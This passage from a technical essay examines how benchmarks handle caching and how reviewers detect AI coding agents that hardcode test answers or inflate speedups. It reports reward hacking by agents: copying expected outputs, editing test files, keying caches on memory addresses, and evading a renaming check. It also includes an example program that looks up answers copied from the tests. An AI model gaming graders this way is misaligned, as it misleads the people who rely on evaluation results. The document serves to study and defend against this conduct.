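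### Emptying the cache or changing the input

A benchmark can depend less on such judgments by timing only the first run, which has the same effect as emptying the cache before every measurement. Programs like `memo_fib` would still score better for reusing results within a single run, but the palindrome checker's cache would not improve its score.

But this method also removes the benefit of NumPy's Fourier constants, which help real programs between runs. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests scientific computing code, instead leaves the cache alone and changes the input each time. When its designers tried going back to fixed inputs, a program by the model Qwen3.8-27B scored a speedup of 5,309. The program had cached its result under the input's memory address and a few sampled values, much like the GPU caches described earlier. On new inputs its speedup was 20, so the improvement was real,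 but the cache had exaggerated it about 265 times.

The choice of method affects different stores in different ways:

| What the program stores | Same input every time | Emptied before each timed call | New input every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of `dropna` | Very large gain | No gain | No gain |
| Memo table of `memo_fib` | Very large gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Fourier constants for one signal length | Gain | No gain | Gain if the length stays the same |
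| Table for 16-bit `exp` | Gain on large arrays | Loss on small arrays | Gain on large arrays |

All four caches pass the origin test, because in each case the program's own code computed what it stored. Testing on new inputs distinguishes the `dropna` cache from the other three. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) proposes a similar standard, that an optimization should keep most of its benefit when the benchmark's data is replaced with equivalent data.

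Benchmarks also guard against caches that are filled honestly. A GPU automatically keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory, so programs can benefit from it without any caching code of their own. Lin and colleagues clear this memory before every timed run in their GPU benchmark. Otherwise, later runs would start with their data already in fast memory, and the average would reflect conditions that users may rarely encounter.

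Testing only on new inputs can also underestimate a cache's benefit. The online shop that stores the prices of its most popular products does receive repeated requests, and a test that never repeats one would show no benefit from storing them. *PERFOPT-Bench* points out that tuning a program for one fixed job can be sound engineering, so a benchmark has to specify whether it measures speed on that job or on a family of similar ones. For the shop, a recording of real requests would show how much repetition to include. For a library function such as `dropna`, the right amount depends on how often programs call it twice on an unchanged table, which neither *SWE-fficiency* nor *PerfAgent* reports.

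## What benchmark rules say about reusing results

MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark of how fast systems run trained AI models, for example to label photographs or translate sentences. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* that its designers banned caching to keep the evaluation simple, although they knew that real services use it. For example, Google Translate doesn't translate "I love you", one of its most frequent requests, from scratch each time.

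The designers did not model this because the share of requests that repeat varies too much between applications for a single figure to suit them all, and because the data sets are small enough for a large system to store the results for every item.

The benchmark draws its queries at random from a data set and can draw the same item more than once. In one of its tests, a system must answer at least 270,336 queries about images. If the data set had 50,000 images, a system that saved every result would compute at most 50,000 answers and look up the other 220,336 or more, a hit rate of about 82%. If lookups took no time, the system would appear more than five times as fast as it really was, and doubling the length of the test would double that factor.

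Reddi and colleagues also say the ban makes the benchmark represent real deployments. The claim sounds odd next to the Google Translate example, but a hit rate that depends on the length of the test isn't realistic either.

In April 2019, MLPerf (2019) published an early version of the rules that bans caching of queries, responses and intermediate results. A system may not combine identical queries or contain any information about the content of the data set. Submitters may convert a model's numbers to a less precise format, but the description of their method must be much smaller than the numbers it produces. This size limit, like the length limit in programming contests, makes it hard to pass off stored data as a method.

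### How MLPerf looks for stored results

MLPerf checks for caching by comparing a run in which every query is about a different item with a run in which the queries repeat items. If the second run is significantly faster, the system is probably reusing results.

Suppose a system takes 10 milliseconds to label an image and 0.1 milliseconds to look up a saved label. A thousand different images take about 10 seconds. A thousand requests for the same image take about 0.11 seconds, because the system labels it once and then looks up the saved label. A system without a cache would take about 10 seconds both times. A small difference wouldn't be strong evidence of saved labels, since the processor's own fast memory might speed up repeated requests slightly.

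The comparison can't detect a table filled before the test with results for the whole data set. A system with such a table would be equally fast in both runs, because it would never have to label an image. MLPerf therefore also replaces the data set with a different one and measures speed and accuracy again. A system that relied on stored results would have to compute the new answers, which would slow it down, or return wrong ones.

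MLPerf also forbids systems from exploiting advance knowledge of the order of the queries. The program that sends them chooses items with a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or *seed*. Anyone who knows the official seed can work out the sequence in advance, so a system could start on an image before it was requested. MLPerf tests for this by running the benchmark with other seeds.

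These checks detect different kinds of stored information:

| What the system has stored | Repeated items | New seed | New data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results saved during the run | Much faster | Little change | Little change if items repeat as often |
| Results for the whole data set, saved beforehand | Little change | Little change | Slower or less accurate |
| The order of the queries | Little change | Slower | Little change if the seed stays the same |

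MLPerf normally doesn't record answers during timed runs, to avoid slowing the system down. This leaves a gap that AI agents have also exploited, where the correctness tests don't examine the code being timed. To cover it, another check records a random selection of answers during a timed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run.

In the first round, reviewers found about 40 problems among roughly 180 results in the stricter of the benchmark's two divisions, and MLPerf released 166 of those results. Reddi and colleagues mention missed accuracy targets and misread rules among the problems, but don't say whether anyone had used a cache.

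### SPEC's four tests for a benchmark special

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes SPEC CPU 2026, a set of 52 benchmarks that measure processors and compilers. Testers can rarely change the source code, but they choose the compiler. A compiler maker could therefore add an optimization that helps these programs and almost nothing else.

SPEC bans such methods and calls them *benchmark specials*. It defines one as a performance method tuned to a SPEC benchmark so artificially or narrowly that it doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. The rules give four tests:

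- **Test A** identifies a special. A method meets it by recognizing the benchmark from something like its name or file path. It also meets the test if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, input files or output files, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.
- **Test B** clears a method. It must speed up at least one independently written piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of 10 runs with the method on and off.
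- **Test C** lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that a real program would be unlikely to meet them.
- **Test D** lists signs that a method is general. Examples include speeding up very different pieces of code and being accepted into a compiler that an open community maintains.

If a real program takes 100 seconds without the method and 98 with it, the gain is about 2%, which is enough to pass Test B. If it takes 99 seconds with the method, the gain is about 1% and the method fails Test B, but failing alone doesn't make it a special.

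SPEC calls tests A and B objective and tests C and D subjective. If a method meets only one of A and B, that normally decides the matter. If it meets both or neither, SPEC uses C and D. Its committee can also review unusual cases.

The ban on using information from the benchmark has exceptions, because nobody could tune a system without learning something about the programs. Testers can try different compiler settings and keep the best ones. For the less restricted of its two kinds of score, SPEC also lets the compiler run a program, record which parts are used most, and rebuild the program accordingly. This first run must use a separate training input, and the timed run uses a larger one.

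### What a system may remember between runs

SPEC CPU runs each program more than once, so it also needs a rule about what a system may store between runs. A tester can run a program three times and report the median time, or run it twice and report the slower time. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds the first time and 10 seconds after that because the system saved results from the first run. The reported time would be 10 seconds with three runs and 100 seconds with two.

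SPEC lets a system adapt to a program during a run, but doesn't let it carry information about that program over to the next run. For example, a processor may have to emulate some instructions in software because it can't execute them directly. During a run, the system may detect these instructions and replace them with faster native ones. It isn't allowed to save the replacements to disk and use them when the program runs again. The ban applies even if the replacements happen to be left in memory.

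SPEC's stated reason is that its benchmarks, unlike real programs, receive the same inputs every time. In the extreme case, a system could recognize the program and its inputs and reduce "the entire execution to a print statement," which would amount to a memo table with one entry for each benchmark.

SPEC forbids the saved instructions because they belong to a particular program and survive from one run to the next. They could still be correct, and their origin isn't suspicious, since the system itself would have produced them while running the program.

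### The Intel results

In 2024 SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published results from SPEC CPU 2017, an earlier version of the benchmark. According to the warning, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, Intel's compiler specifically improved performance on one program, xalancbmk, "using a priori knowledge." The program converts documents from one format to another and appears in two of the benchmark's suites. The warning 
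applies to results from compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0, most of which came from machines with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors.

Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That score is a geometric mean of ten benchmarks, so if only one of them changed, it must have run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10 ≈ 2.37).

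In its warning, SPEC objected to where the knowledge behind the optimization came from. It didn't explain what that knowledge was or how the compiler used it, and it didn't accuse Intel of storing outputs. The benchmark presumably still computed its answers. If so, the origin test wouldn't apply, because it covers only stored answers.

The 2026 tests didn't apply to these results, but an optimization that depended on information available only from xalancbmk would meet Test A. Intel could respond by showing that the optimization also sped up an independent program by more than 1.75%. It would then meet both objective tests, and SPEC would have to use Tests C and D.

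### Applying the rules to three caches

A system may cache the results of a slow pure function, computing each one with its own general-purpose code. It could fill the cache during a run, keep it for later runs, or fill it before the benchmark starts because someone already knows the inputs.

| Cache | Origin test, applied to values | MLPerf's 2019 rules | SPEC CPU 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled within one run | Passes | Forbid reuse between queries | Allow it if the method isn't a benchmark special |
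| Kept between runs | Passes | Forbid it | Forbid it |
| Filled in advance with known inputs | Passes | Forbid it | Forbid it |

The first row differs because *run* means different things in the two benchmarks. An MLPerf run consists of thousands of separate requests, which in real life might come from thousands of people. In SPEC CPU, it is one execution of one program. A compiler that added a memo table to the recursive Fibonacci function would save work within a single execution, and users would get the same benefit. SPEC would have no reason to object if the compiler did this for other programs too.

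The cache in the last row passes the origin test only because the test applies to values, not keys. Its keys come from the benchmark, which both organizations object to. SPEC bans benchmark inputs and outputs inside the compiler, so the ban covers the keys as well as the answers.

The origin test and the benchmark rules all reject a table copied from the benchmark's expected outputs. The origin test can also reject a program that the rules would allow. Suppose a compiler recognized the slow loop that computes a CRC-32 checksum and replaced it with the usual table. The finished program would fail the origin test, as the default version of zlib does. But the optimization would pass Test B if it made an ordinary ZIP program more than 1.75% faster, and Test A wouldn't apply because a compiler writer can learn the CRC-32 polynomial without a SPEC benchmark.

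SPEC also takes a program's failure on a valid input outside the benchmark as evidence that a run-time optimization is unsafe, if the program handles that input correctly without the optimization. This rule would count against the GPU caches that used memory addresses as keys, even if they gave correct answers throughout the benchmark.

These criteria make sense because SPEC describes a published result as a declaration that other people can obtain the same performance. Someone who buys a computer mainly cares whether it will be as fast on their own work, not which program computed a stored answer.

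SPEC assumes that testers are honest and relies heavily on them to follow the rules. It uses no independent auditors for SPEC CPU, and it encourages but does not require peer review before publication.

### Prompts that begin with the same text

Banning caches is hardest to justify for language models. A model reads a prompt as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes arrays of numbers for each one. If two prompts begin with the same text, the arrays for that text are identical. *Kalypso* (2026), a paper on running language models efficiently, explains that a server can compute these arrays once and process only the new part of the second prompt, a technique called *prefix caching*.

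Suppose a company puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every customer's question, and a typical question has 50 tokens. Without the cache, the server processes 2,050 tokens for each request. With it, the server processes only 50 for each request after the first, as long as the stored arrays stay in memory. The server still has to generate each answer from scratch.

The arrays for a word depend on everything before it, so the word alone would be an unsafe key. *vLLM*, a program for running language models, builds each key from a block of tokens and all the tokens before it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the method "almost a free lunch" because it doesn't change the model's output. The method also passes the origin test, since the model's ordinary computation produces every array.

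MLPerf's 2019 ban on caching intermediate results, read literally, would cover prefix caching between requests, but MLPerf wrote the rule before it tested large language models. MLCommons, which now runs the benchmark, still refers readers to the 2019 paper for its guiding principles, though MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says that the current rules are the official source of truth. The announcement of version 6.0 (MLCommons, 2026) sets out several new requirements for language models but doesn't mention prefix caching, so it doesn't settle whether the old ban applies.

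Two of the new requirements address the fact that accuracy and speed are tested on different tasks. For the model GPT-OSS 120B, MLPerf now measures accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, and speed on summaries of medical articles. One new check measures accuracy on science questions while the system runs in its speed mode. The other requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of the reference system's, since a system could finish sooner by writing less.

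MLCommons also restricts *speculative decoding*, in which a small predictor guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, which saves time when the guesses are correct. In a new test of the model DeepSeek-R1, submitters can use this method only with the official predictor, which they can't train further. Otherwise, someone could train the predictor on answers to the benchmark's questions, and its guesses would nearly always be right during the test. The main model would still check every token, so the answers would be sound, but users with other questions wouldn't get the same speed. Training the predictor this way would have much the same effect as filling a cache from the tests, even without a lookup table.

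### Whether a ban is fair to useful caches

A ban on prefix caching would hide a benefit that many users get. Liao, Qureshi and colleagues at Databricks report that prefix caching let their service handle 2.5 times as much work with GPT-OSS and cut the median waiting time to a third. Databricks sells access to language models, so these are figures for its own product, but large gains are plausible when thousands of requests begin with the same instructions.

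A ban on caching can also rank systems wrongly. Suppose one server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second and has no cache, while another processes 8,000 and has one. With caching banned, the first server ranks higher. If the second finds 20% of its tokens in the cache, the two are equally fast. At 60%, the second handles 20,000 tokens per second, twice as many as the first. A customer whose prompts are mostly shared instructions would choose the slower server if they relied on the benchmark.

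If a benchmark allowed every cache, its result would depend on how often it happened to repeat a prompt. The research firm SemiAnalysis handles this problem by running separate tests in its InferenceX benchmark. It normally turns prefix caching off for prompts made of random tokens, where any hits would be artificial. It leaves caching on for AgentX, a test that replays sessions in which AI agents repeatedly send back a growing conversation.

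SemiAnalysis describes the results without caching as a baseline and reports the hit rate with each AgentX result. The hit rate depends partly on the system. A server with more memory can keep more prompts, and one that manages its memory badly may delete an entry just before a request would use it, so a ban on caching would also conceal those differences.

*LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft proposal for common terms, also lists the cache hit rate as a separate measurement, along with how much caching shortens the wait for the first token. A customer whose prompts rarely repeat can use both figures to see how much of a server's speed to disregard.

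The choice may become harder to enforce as testing moves online. MLCommons (2026) introduced MLPerf Endpoints to test services that customers reach over a network, and the benchmark requires only the service's web address. The announcement doesn't say how the benchmark will treat caches. A tester who can't inspect the server can still compare its speed on new and repeated prompts, as MLPerf did in 2019, but a difference would show that the service reuses something without showing what it has stored.

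## How to check where a table's contents came from

A reviewer who can read and run a program can check more than a tester who has only a web address. The reviewer can trace each write to the table, run the program without the table, recompute the entries, try new inputs, and time the first call separately from later ones. Each check misses some bad tables, and two also reject good ones.

One small task is enough to compare them. A program must count the divisors of a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the grader's tests use 12, 60, 97, 360 and 720. Here are six solutions, along with the slow general path that most of them use:

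```python
def divisors(n):                               # the general path
    return sum(n % d == 0 for d in range(1, n + 1))

memo = {}
def ordinary(n):
    if n not in memo:
        memo[n] = divisors(n)
    return memo[n]

GENERATED = [1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4, ...]  # printed by make_table.py
def with_generator(n):
    return GENERATED[n - 1]

TYPED = [1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4, ...]      # origin unknown
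def without_generator(n):
    return TYPED[n - 1]

ANSWERS = {12: 6, 60: 12, 97: 2, 360: 24, 720: 30}   # copied from the tests
def answers_first(n):
    if n in ANSWERS:
        return ANSWERS[n]
    return divisors(n)

ready = {n: divisors(n) for n in (12, 60, 97, 360, 720)}   # filled on loading
def prefilled(n):
    if n not in ready:
        ready[n] = divisors(n)
    return ready[n]

count_itself = True                            # a setting the user can change
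def count(n):
    return divisors(n) if count_itself else divisors(n) - 1

saved = {}
def hidden_setting(n):
    if n not in saved:
        saved[n] = count(n)
    return saved[n]
```

All six programs pass the five tests. The two with static tables don't contain `divisors`, so they have no general path. We assume that each static table has all 1,000 entries and that all are correct.

### Tracing each write

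The reviewer finds every line that puts something in the table and checks that the value came from a call of the general path with the same key. In `ordinary` there is only one such line, and it clearly qualifies. A larger program may write to its table from many files, so it helps to replace the dictionary with one that checks each write:

```python
class Watched(dict):
    def __setitem__(self, key, value):
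        assert (key, value) in computed, key
        super().__setitem__(key, value)
```

Before the run, the reviewer changes `divisors` so that it adds each argument and its result to a set called `computed`. The program then stops if a table entry has no matching call. This check doesn't cover entries written directly in the source code, like those in `ANSWERS`, so the reviewer has to search for those separately.

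The trace has to compare keys as well as values. The GPU programs described earlier stored genuine results with memory addresses as keys, so a trace that compared only the values would not have flagged them.

The source of a static table is outside the program. `GENERATED` came from `make_table.py`, which the reviewer can run again. `ANSWERS` came from the test file, but the reviewer can trace it there only if someone kept a record of what the agent did. The judge in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* reads such a record, with the instruction to "judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." Under this rule, an agent may read general documentation online but may not download the expected outputs.

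Tracing misses `prefilled`, because `divisors` computed every entry, and `hidden_setting`, because the stored value came from the general path. It also takes more skilled work than the other checks, since someone has to understand the code.

### Running without the table

The reviewer makes every lookup miss and compares the outputs with those of the normal program. Emptying the table once isn't enough, because the program starts to refill it. If a Python function uses `lru_cache`, the reviewer can call the original function through its `__wrapped__` attribute, but if the function calls itself, the inner calls still use the cache.

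Comparing the program's results with and without the table directly tests the claim that a table filled by the general path affects only speed. It can also catch a stale entry. For example, calling `hidden_setting(12)` stores 6. If the user then sets `count_itself` to `False`, the same call still returns 6 with the table but returns 5 without it. A reviewer who never changes the setting won't see this difference.

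The static-table programs and the default version of zlib stop working immediately, which shows only that they have no other source of answers. `answers_first` and `prefilled` both pass, because `divisors` gives the same five answers.

The check is easy to set up but can take a long time to run, because programmers usually add tables to avoid a slow general path.

### Recomputing the entries

The reviewer can also run the general path on every stored key and compare the results with the table. For `without_generator`, someone would first have to write a general path. If a question has several right answers, the stored and recomputed values may differ and both be right, so the reviewer has to check that the stored value satisfies the problem.

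A table that passes this check is correct for now, if the general path is correct. Passing doesn't show whether the general path produced the entries, or why the table has these keys and no others. The compiler table that Zhao and colleagues found would probably have passed, because its entries were genuine GCC output.

At one second per entry, recomputing a million entries takes eleven and a half days, so reviewers of large tables have to sample. If a share p of the entries is wrong, a random sample of n entries misses every error with probability (1 − p)^n. With 1% wrong and a sample of 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by p:

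| Share of entries that are wrong | Random entries needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the table hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Random sampling works well for finding accidental errors, such as those from a faulty generator, if there are enough of them, but it is likely to miss a few entries that someone changed deliberately. Suppose a table had a million correct entries, and an agent changed five of them to match five faulty tests. A random sample of 300 has about a 0.15% chance of including any of the five. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to recompute about 45% of the table. Those five entries could decide the whole score, because the tests may not look up any others.

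A better approach is to record which entries the program looks up during the graded run and recompute each one. In this example, five calls to the general path would find all five changes. A random sample is still useful for the rest of the table, which users will rely on later.

### Trying new inputs

A reviewer can test the whole program on new inputs without seeing the code. Zhao and colleagues exposed the compiler table this way. But new inputs don't expose a table that covers every input the task allows. They also don't expose `answers_first` or `prefilled`, because `divisors` handles any number missing from their tables, or `hidden_setting`, because a new number is never in its table.

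The main difficulty is that someone has to know the right answers. A trusted reference program can supply them. You can also change an old question in a way that has a known effect on the answer. For example, multiplying a number by a prime that doesn't divide it doubles its number of divisors. Since 12 has 6 divisors, 84 (12 × 7) must have 12.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) applies this idea to logic puzzles in which a model has to find a rule from examples. The rule might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car, but a model can also pass by listing the answers, such as that `train0` is eastbound. The test renames every train but keeps its cars the same, so the rule still works and the list fails. This catches only shortcuts that depend on what the grader changed. One agent in the compiler tasks described earlier got past a similar test by removing variable names from its keys.

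The sampling formula applies here too. Testing ten random inputs will almost certainly expose errors in a program that is wrong on half of all inputs, but a program that is wrong on 5% of them has a 60% chance of passing all ten tests.

### Timing the first call

The reviewer starts a new process, times one call, and then times the same call again. In `ordinary`, the first call for 720 tries 720 possible divisors, and the second is a single lookup. If the second call is much faster, the program probably stores results. MLPerf's test with repeated queries works the same way. Scoring only the first call removes the benefit of caches like those in *PerfAgent*, which reused a result each time the timed loop repeated a call.

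`prefilled` shows no gap because it filled its table while loading. To detect this, the reviewer can compare the first call for 720 with the first call for 719, which isn't in the tests. The general path does almost the same amount of work for both, so a large difference suggests that the program already had one of the answers. This comparison also detects `answers_first`.

The reviewer should also check the outputs of later calls. Lin and colleagues list GPU programs that stopped doing the calculation once they had passed a correctness check. In response, the researchers checked correctness several times with random inputs.

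Timing requires no knowledge of the code, but it takes many repetitions to get a stable measurement, and a first call can be slow for reasons unrelated to caching.

### What the checks find in the six programs

The last column of this table is for inputs from the tests:

| Program | Trace each write | Run without the table | Recompute entries | New inputs | First call and later calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
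| `ordinary` | Passes | Same answers | All match | Right | Slow, then fast |
| `with_generator` | Leads to the generator | Stops working | All match | Right | All fast |
| `without_generator` | Leads nowhere | Stops working | Needs a new general path | Right | All fast |
| `answers_first` | Leads to the tests | Same answers | All match | Right, but slower | All fast |
| `prefilled` | Passes | Same answers | All match | Right, but slower | All fast |
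| `hidden_setting` | Passes | Different if the setting has changed | Some differ if the setting has changed | Right | Slow, then fast |

Tracing is the only check that directly tests where a table's contents came from, but it is a poor way to judge these programs. `prefilled` passes even though its speed on the tests is misleading, and `hidden_setting` passes even though it can return wrong answers. `with_generator` is correct and equally fast on every allowed input, but it fails unless the reviewer accepts a generator outside the program.

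The clearest sign of trouble in `answers_first` and `prefilled` is that they are slower on new inputs than on the tests. Comparing those speeds detects both tables, even though one came from the test file and the other from the program's own general path. If the grader scores only correctness, neither table affects the result.

A reviewer will find the fault in `hidden_setting` only if they think to change the setting. Even then, it may be unclear whether to call the program a hack. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how agents write GPU code, tells its reviewers to test suspected caching with two calls on different inputs. They count reused results as reward hacking if the program gains speed or score from them, and as a bug otherwise. By that rule, `hidden_setting` would be a hack in a speed test that repeated its inputs, even if its author had only forgotten about the setting.

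### EvilGenie's comparison of three detectors

The EvilGenie benchmark (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measures how well some of these checks work on programs that agents wrote. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent got a folder containing the problem, a file for the solution, a testing script, and most of the tests with their expected outputs. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder, so it could easily copy the answers or change the tests.

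They used three detectors. The first was a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, which the agent never saw. Language-model judges read each solution, and a script checked for edits to the test files. A person reviewed any solution that a detector flagged.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several right answers. One problem asked for a pair of numbers, and for the input 1 any pair of the form (A, 1) was right. The test accepted only (20250126, 1), which an agent could hardly produce without copying it. The rates of hardcoding were very different on these problems:

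| Agent | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

On the clear problems these percentages represent one, three and zero solutions. On the ambiguous ones they represent four, three and two.

Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to what the judges had already found. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but only seven were reward hacks. Three were correct but too slow, one missed an unusual case, and three used rules of thumb that worked on many inputs. Three more solutions by Claude Code used such rules and passed every test, including the held-out ones. The small number of extra tests may explain this, since by the sampling formula, ten or fewer will often miss a program that fails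 on a few percent of inputs.

Some agents also hardcoded so few answers that they failed the visible tests, so a grader who examined only passing solutions would have missed them. Held-out tests still helped, because no hardcoded solution to a clear problem passed all of them. They also take little compute to run, so they could serve as a first filter.

The judges did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and, as far as Gabor and colleagues could tell, missed none. The result is encouraging, but it rests on 12 confirmed cases, some of them from ambiguous problems, and people checked only a sample of the solutions that no detector had flagged.

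GPT-5 missed two cases on the ambiguous problems, both involving faulty tests. One problem asked for positive integers, but a test for the input 27 expected 3 and 0. An agent added a rule that returned this wrong answer. The judge saw only the problem and the final code, so the rule probably looked like an ordinary mistake.

Faulty tests can help show where a table came from. Correct tables are identical whoever made them, but a table that repeats an unusual mistake probably came from the same source as the mistake. Gabor and colleagues compare their benchmark, EvilGenie, with ImpossibleBench, whose designers deliberately changed tests so that no honest solution could pass. On those tests, GPT-5 cheated around 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 around 5%, far less than on EvilGenie's ambiguous problems. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hardcode an answer that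 is right but arbitrary than one that is wrong. If so, planting errors in tests will fail to catch some agents that copy correct answers.

Newer models still hardcode answers to such problems. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested 14 models on nine ambiguous problems, including at least two from EvilGenie, with 45 runs per model. The share of runs with hardcoding or edited test files ranged from 0% for two models to 55.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

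That study gave some agents a written policy that defines reward hacking as an approach that "would not work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment." `answers_first` does work on unseen inputs, so it seems to fall outside the definition. But the policy also prohibits detecting a test and returning its expected value, which `answers_first` does.

### Whether judges can tell memoization from hardcoding

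No published work from 2026 appears to measure how well judges or program analysis tools separate memoization from hardcoding. EvilGenie doesn't settle the question either. Gabor and colleagues note that precomputing frequent or difficult cases is a normal optimization that can look like hardcoding. They instruct the judge to classify hardcoded outputs as hacks, but also tell it that returning precomputed answers for recognized inputs "may be valid optimization." `answers_first` fits both descriptions. A judge that can't see the tests can't know that the five keys in `answers_first` came from them.

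The closest work is TRACE, a benchmark that Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. It contains 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them without reward hacks. A language model wrote the sessions and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when given several to compare. The score is a macro F1, which balances missed hacks against false alarms. The judges were models from January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

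TRACE's list of 54 hacks includes lookup tables for the visible tests and caches filled in advance with expected results. It also includes recalculating the same values "repeatedly instead of caching", so a judge has to look for programs that store too little as well as too much. Deshpande and colleagues don't report separate scores for these three hacks.

When the same model repeated its judging, the reported agreement was perfect for the category that contains hardcoded test outputs, but only 57.1% for runtime manipulation, the category that contains prefilled caches. Both figures also cover other hacks, but they suggest that judges find an obvious table of test answers much easier to classify than a suspicious cache.

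Better instructions may help the judge. Ustaomeroglu and Qu require their judge to quote the lines that hardcode test outputs, so a human reviewer can check them. Their rules count a fixed guess as hardcoding only if it is a test's expected output, so the judge has to compare the code with the tests.

Program analysis could in principle do the tracing automatically. A tool could label every value that a program or agent reads from the test file and follow the labels through later calculations. This would find `answers_first` if the tool was running when the agent copied the answers, but not if it was applied only to the finished program.

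*PERFOPT-Bench* combines several methods because "neither automated checks nor expert intuition alone suffices." An automated screen flags suspicious results, then reviewers look at hidden tests, timing logs and the agent's actions, and experts decide the borderline cases. This is practical for seven combinations of models and agent software on twelve tasks, but it would be far too slow for training runs that grade huge numbers of programs.

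### Inputs that don't exist until grading

A grader can avoid much of this work by making it impossible to store the answers. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. In 18 of the tasks, the agent must speed up parts of a real library without changing its output.

For these tasks, the grader generates its inputs only when it runs, so an agent can't fill a cache with the answers beforehand. The grader also uses different inputs to check correctness and to measure speed, so a program can't compute an answer during the correctness check and reuse it during the timed run.

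A cache can still return stored answers when inputs repeat within the timed run. While developing the benchmark, the designers attacked their own graders, and in one attack they added a cache to BoringSSL, a cryptography library. The cache made an AES encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The designers now change the input slightly on every timed call, so an exact-match cache misses each time.

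One function's inflated speedup could have affected whether an agent passed a step. An agent passes only if its code is correct and the geometric mean of its speedups exceeds that of the reference solution. In a hypothetical step with five functions, a speedup of 194 on one and no improvement on the other four would give a mean of about 2.9. That would exceed the speedups required for all five steps of the Apache Arrow task, which range from 1.2 to 2.8.

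Agents also have the most to gain from being faster, because 88.2% of the optimization steps that failed to earn full credit had correct output but were too slow. A very large speedup doesn't prove caching, because correct solutions still reached an average speedup of up to 215 on a single step with these defenses in place.

In other tasks the agent implements a public standard, and the official tests and their answers are online. Zeng and colleagues therefore add altered versions of these tests. For Ethereum, a blockchain system, they change details such as account balances, so a stored answer to the original test is wrong for the altered one.

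This design would remove the advantage of `answers_first` and `prefilled` without anyone reading their code. Their tables would contain none of the tested answers, so both programs would run at the speed of `divisors`. In a task as small as counting divisors up to 1,000, both static tables would still score well, because they already contain every answer the grader could test. The design also needs a trusted program to compute the right output for each new input. The optimization tasks can use the original library, which is correct though slow, but many programming tasks have no equivalent.
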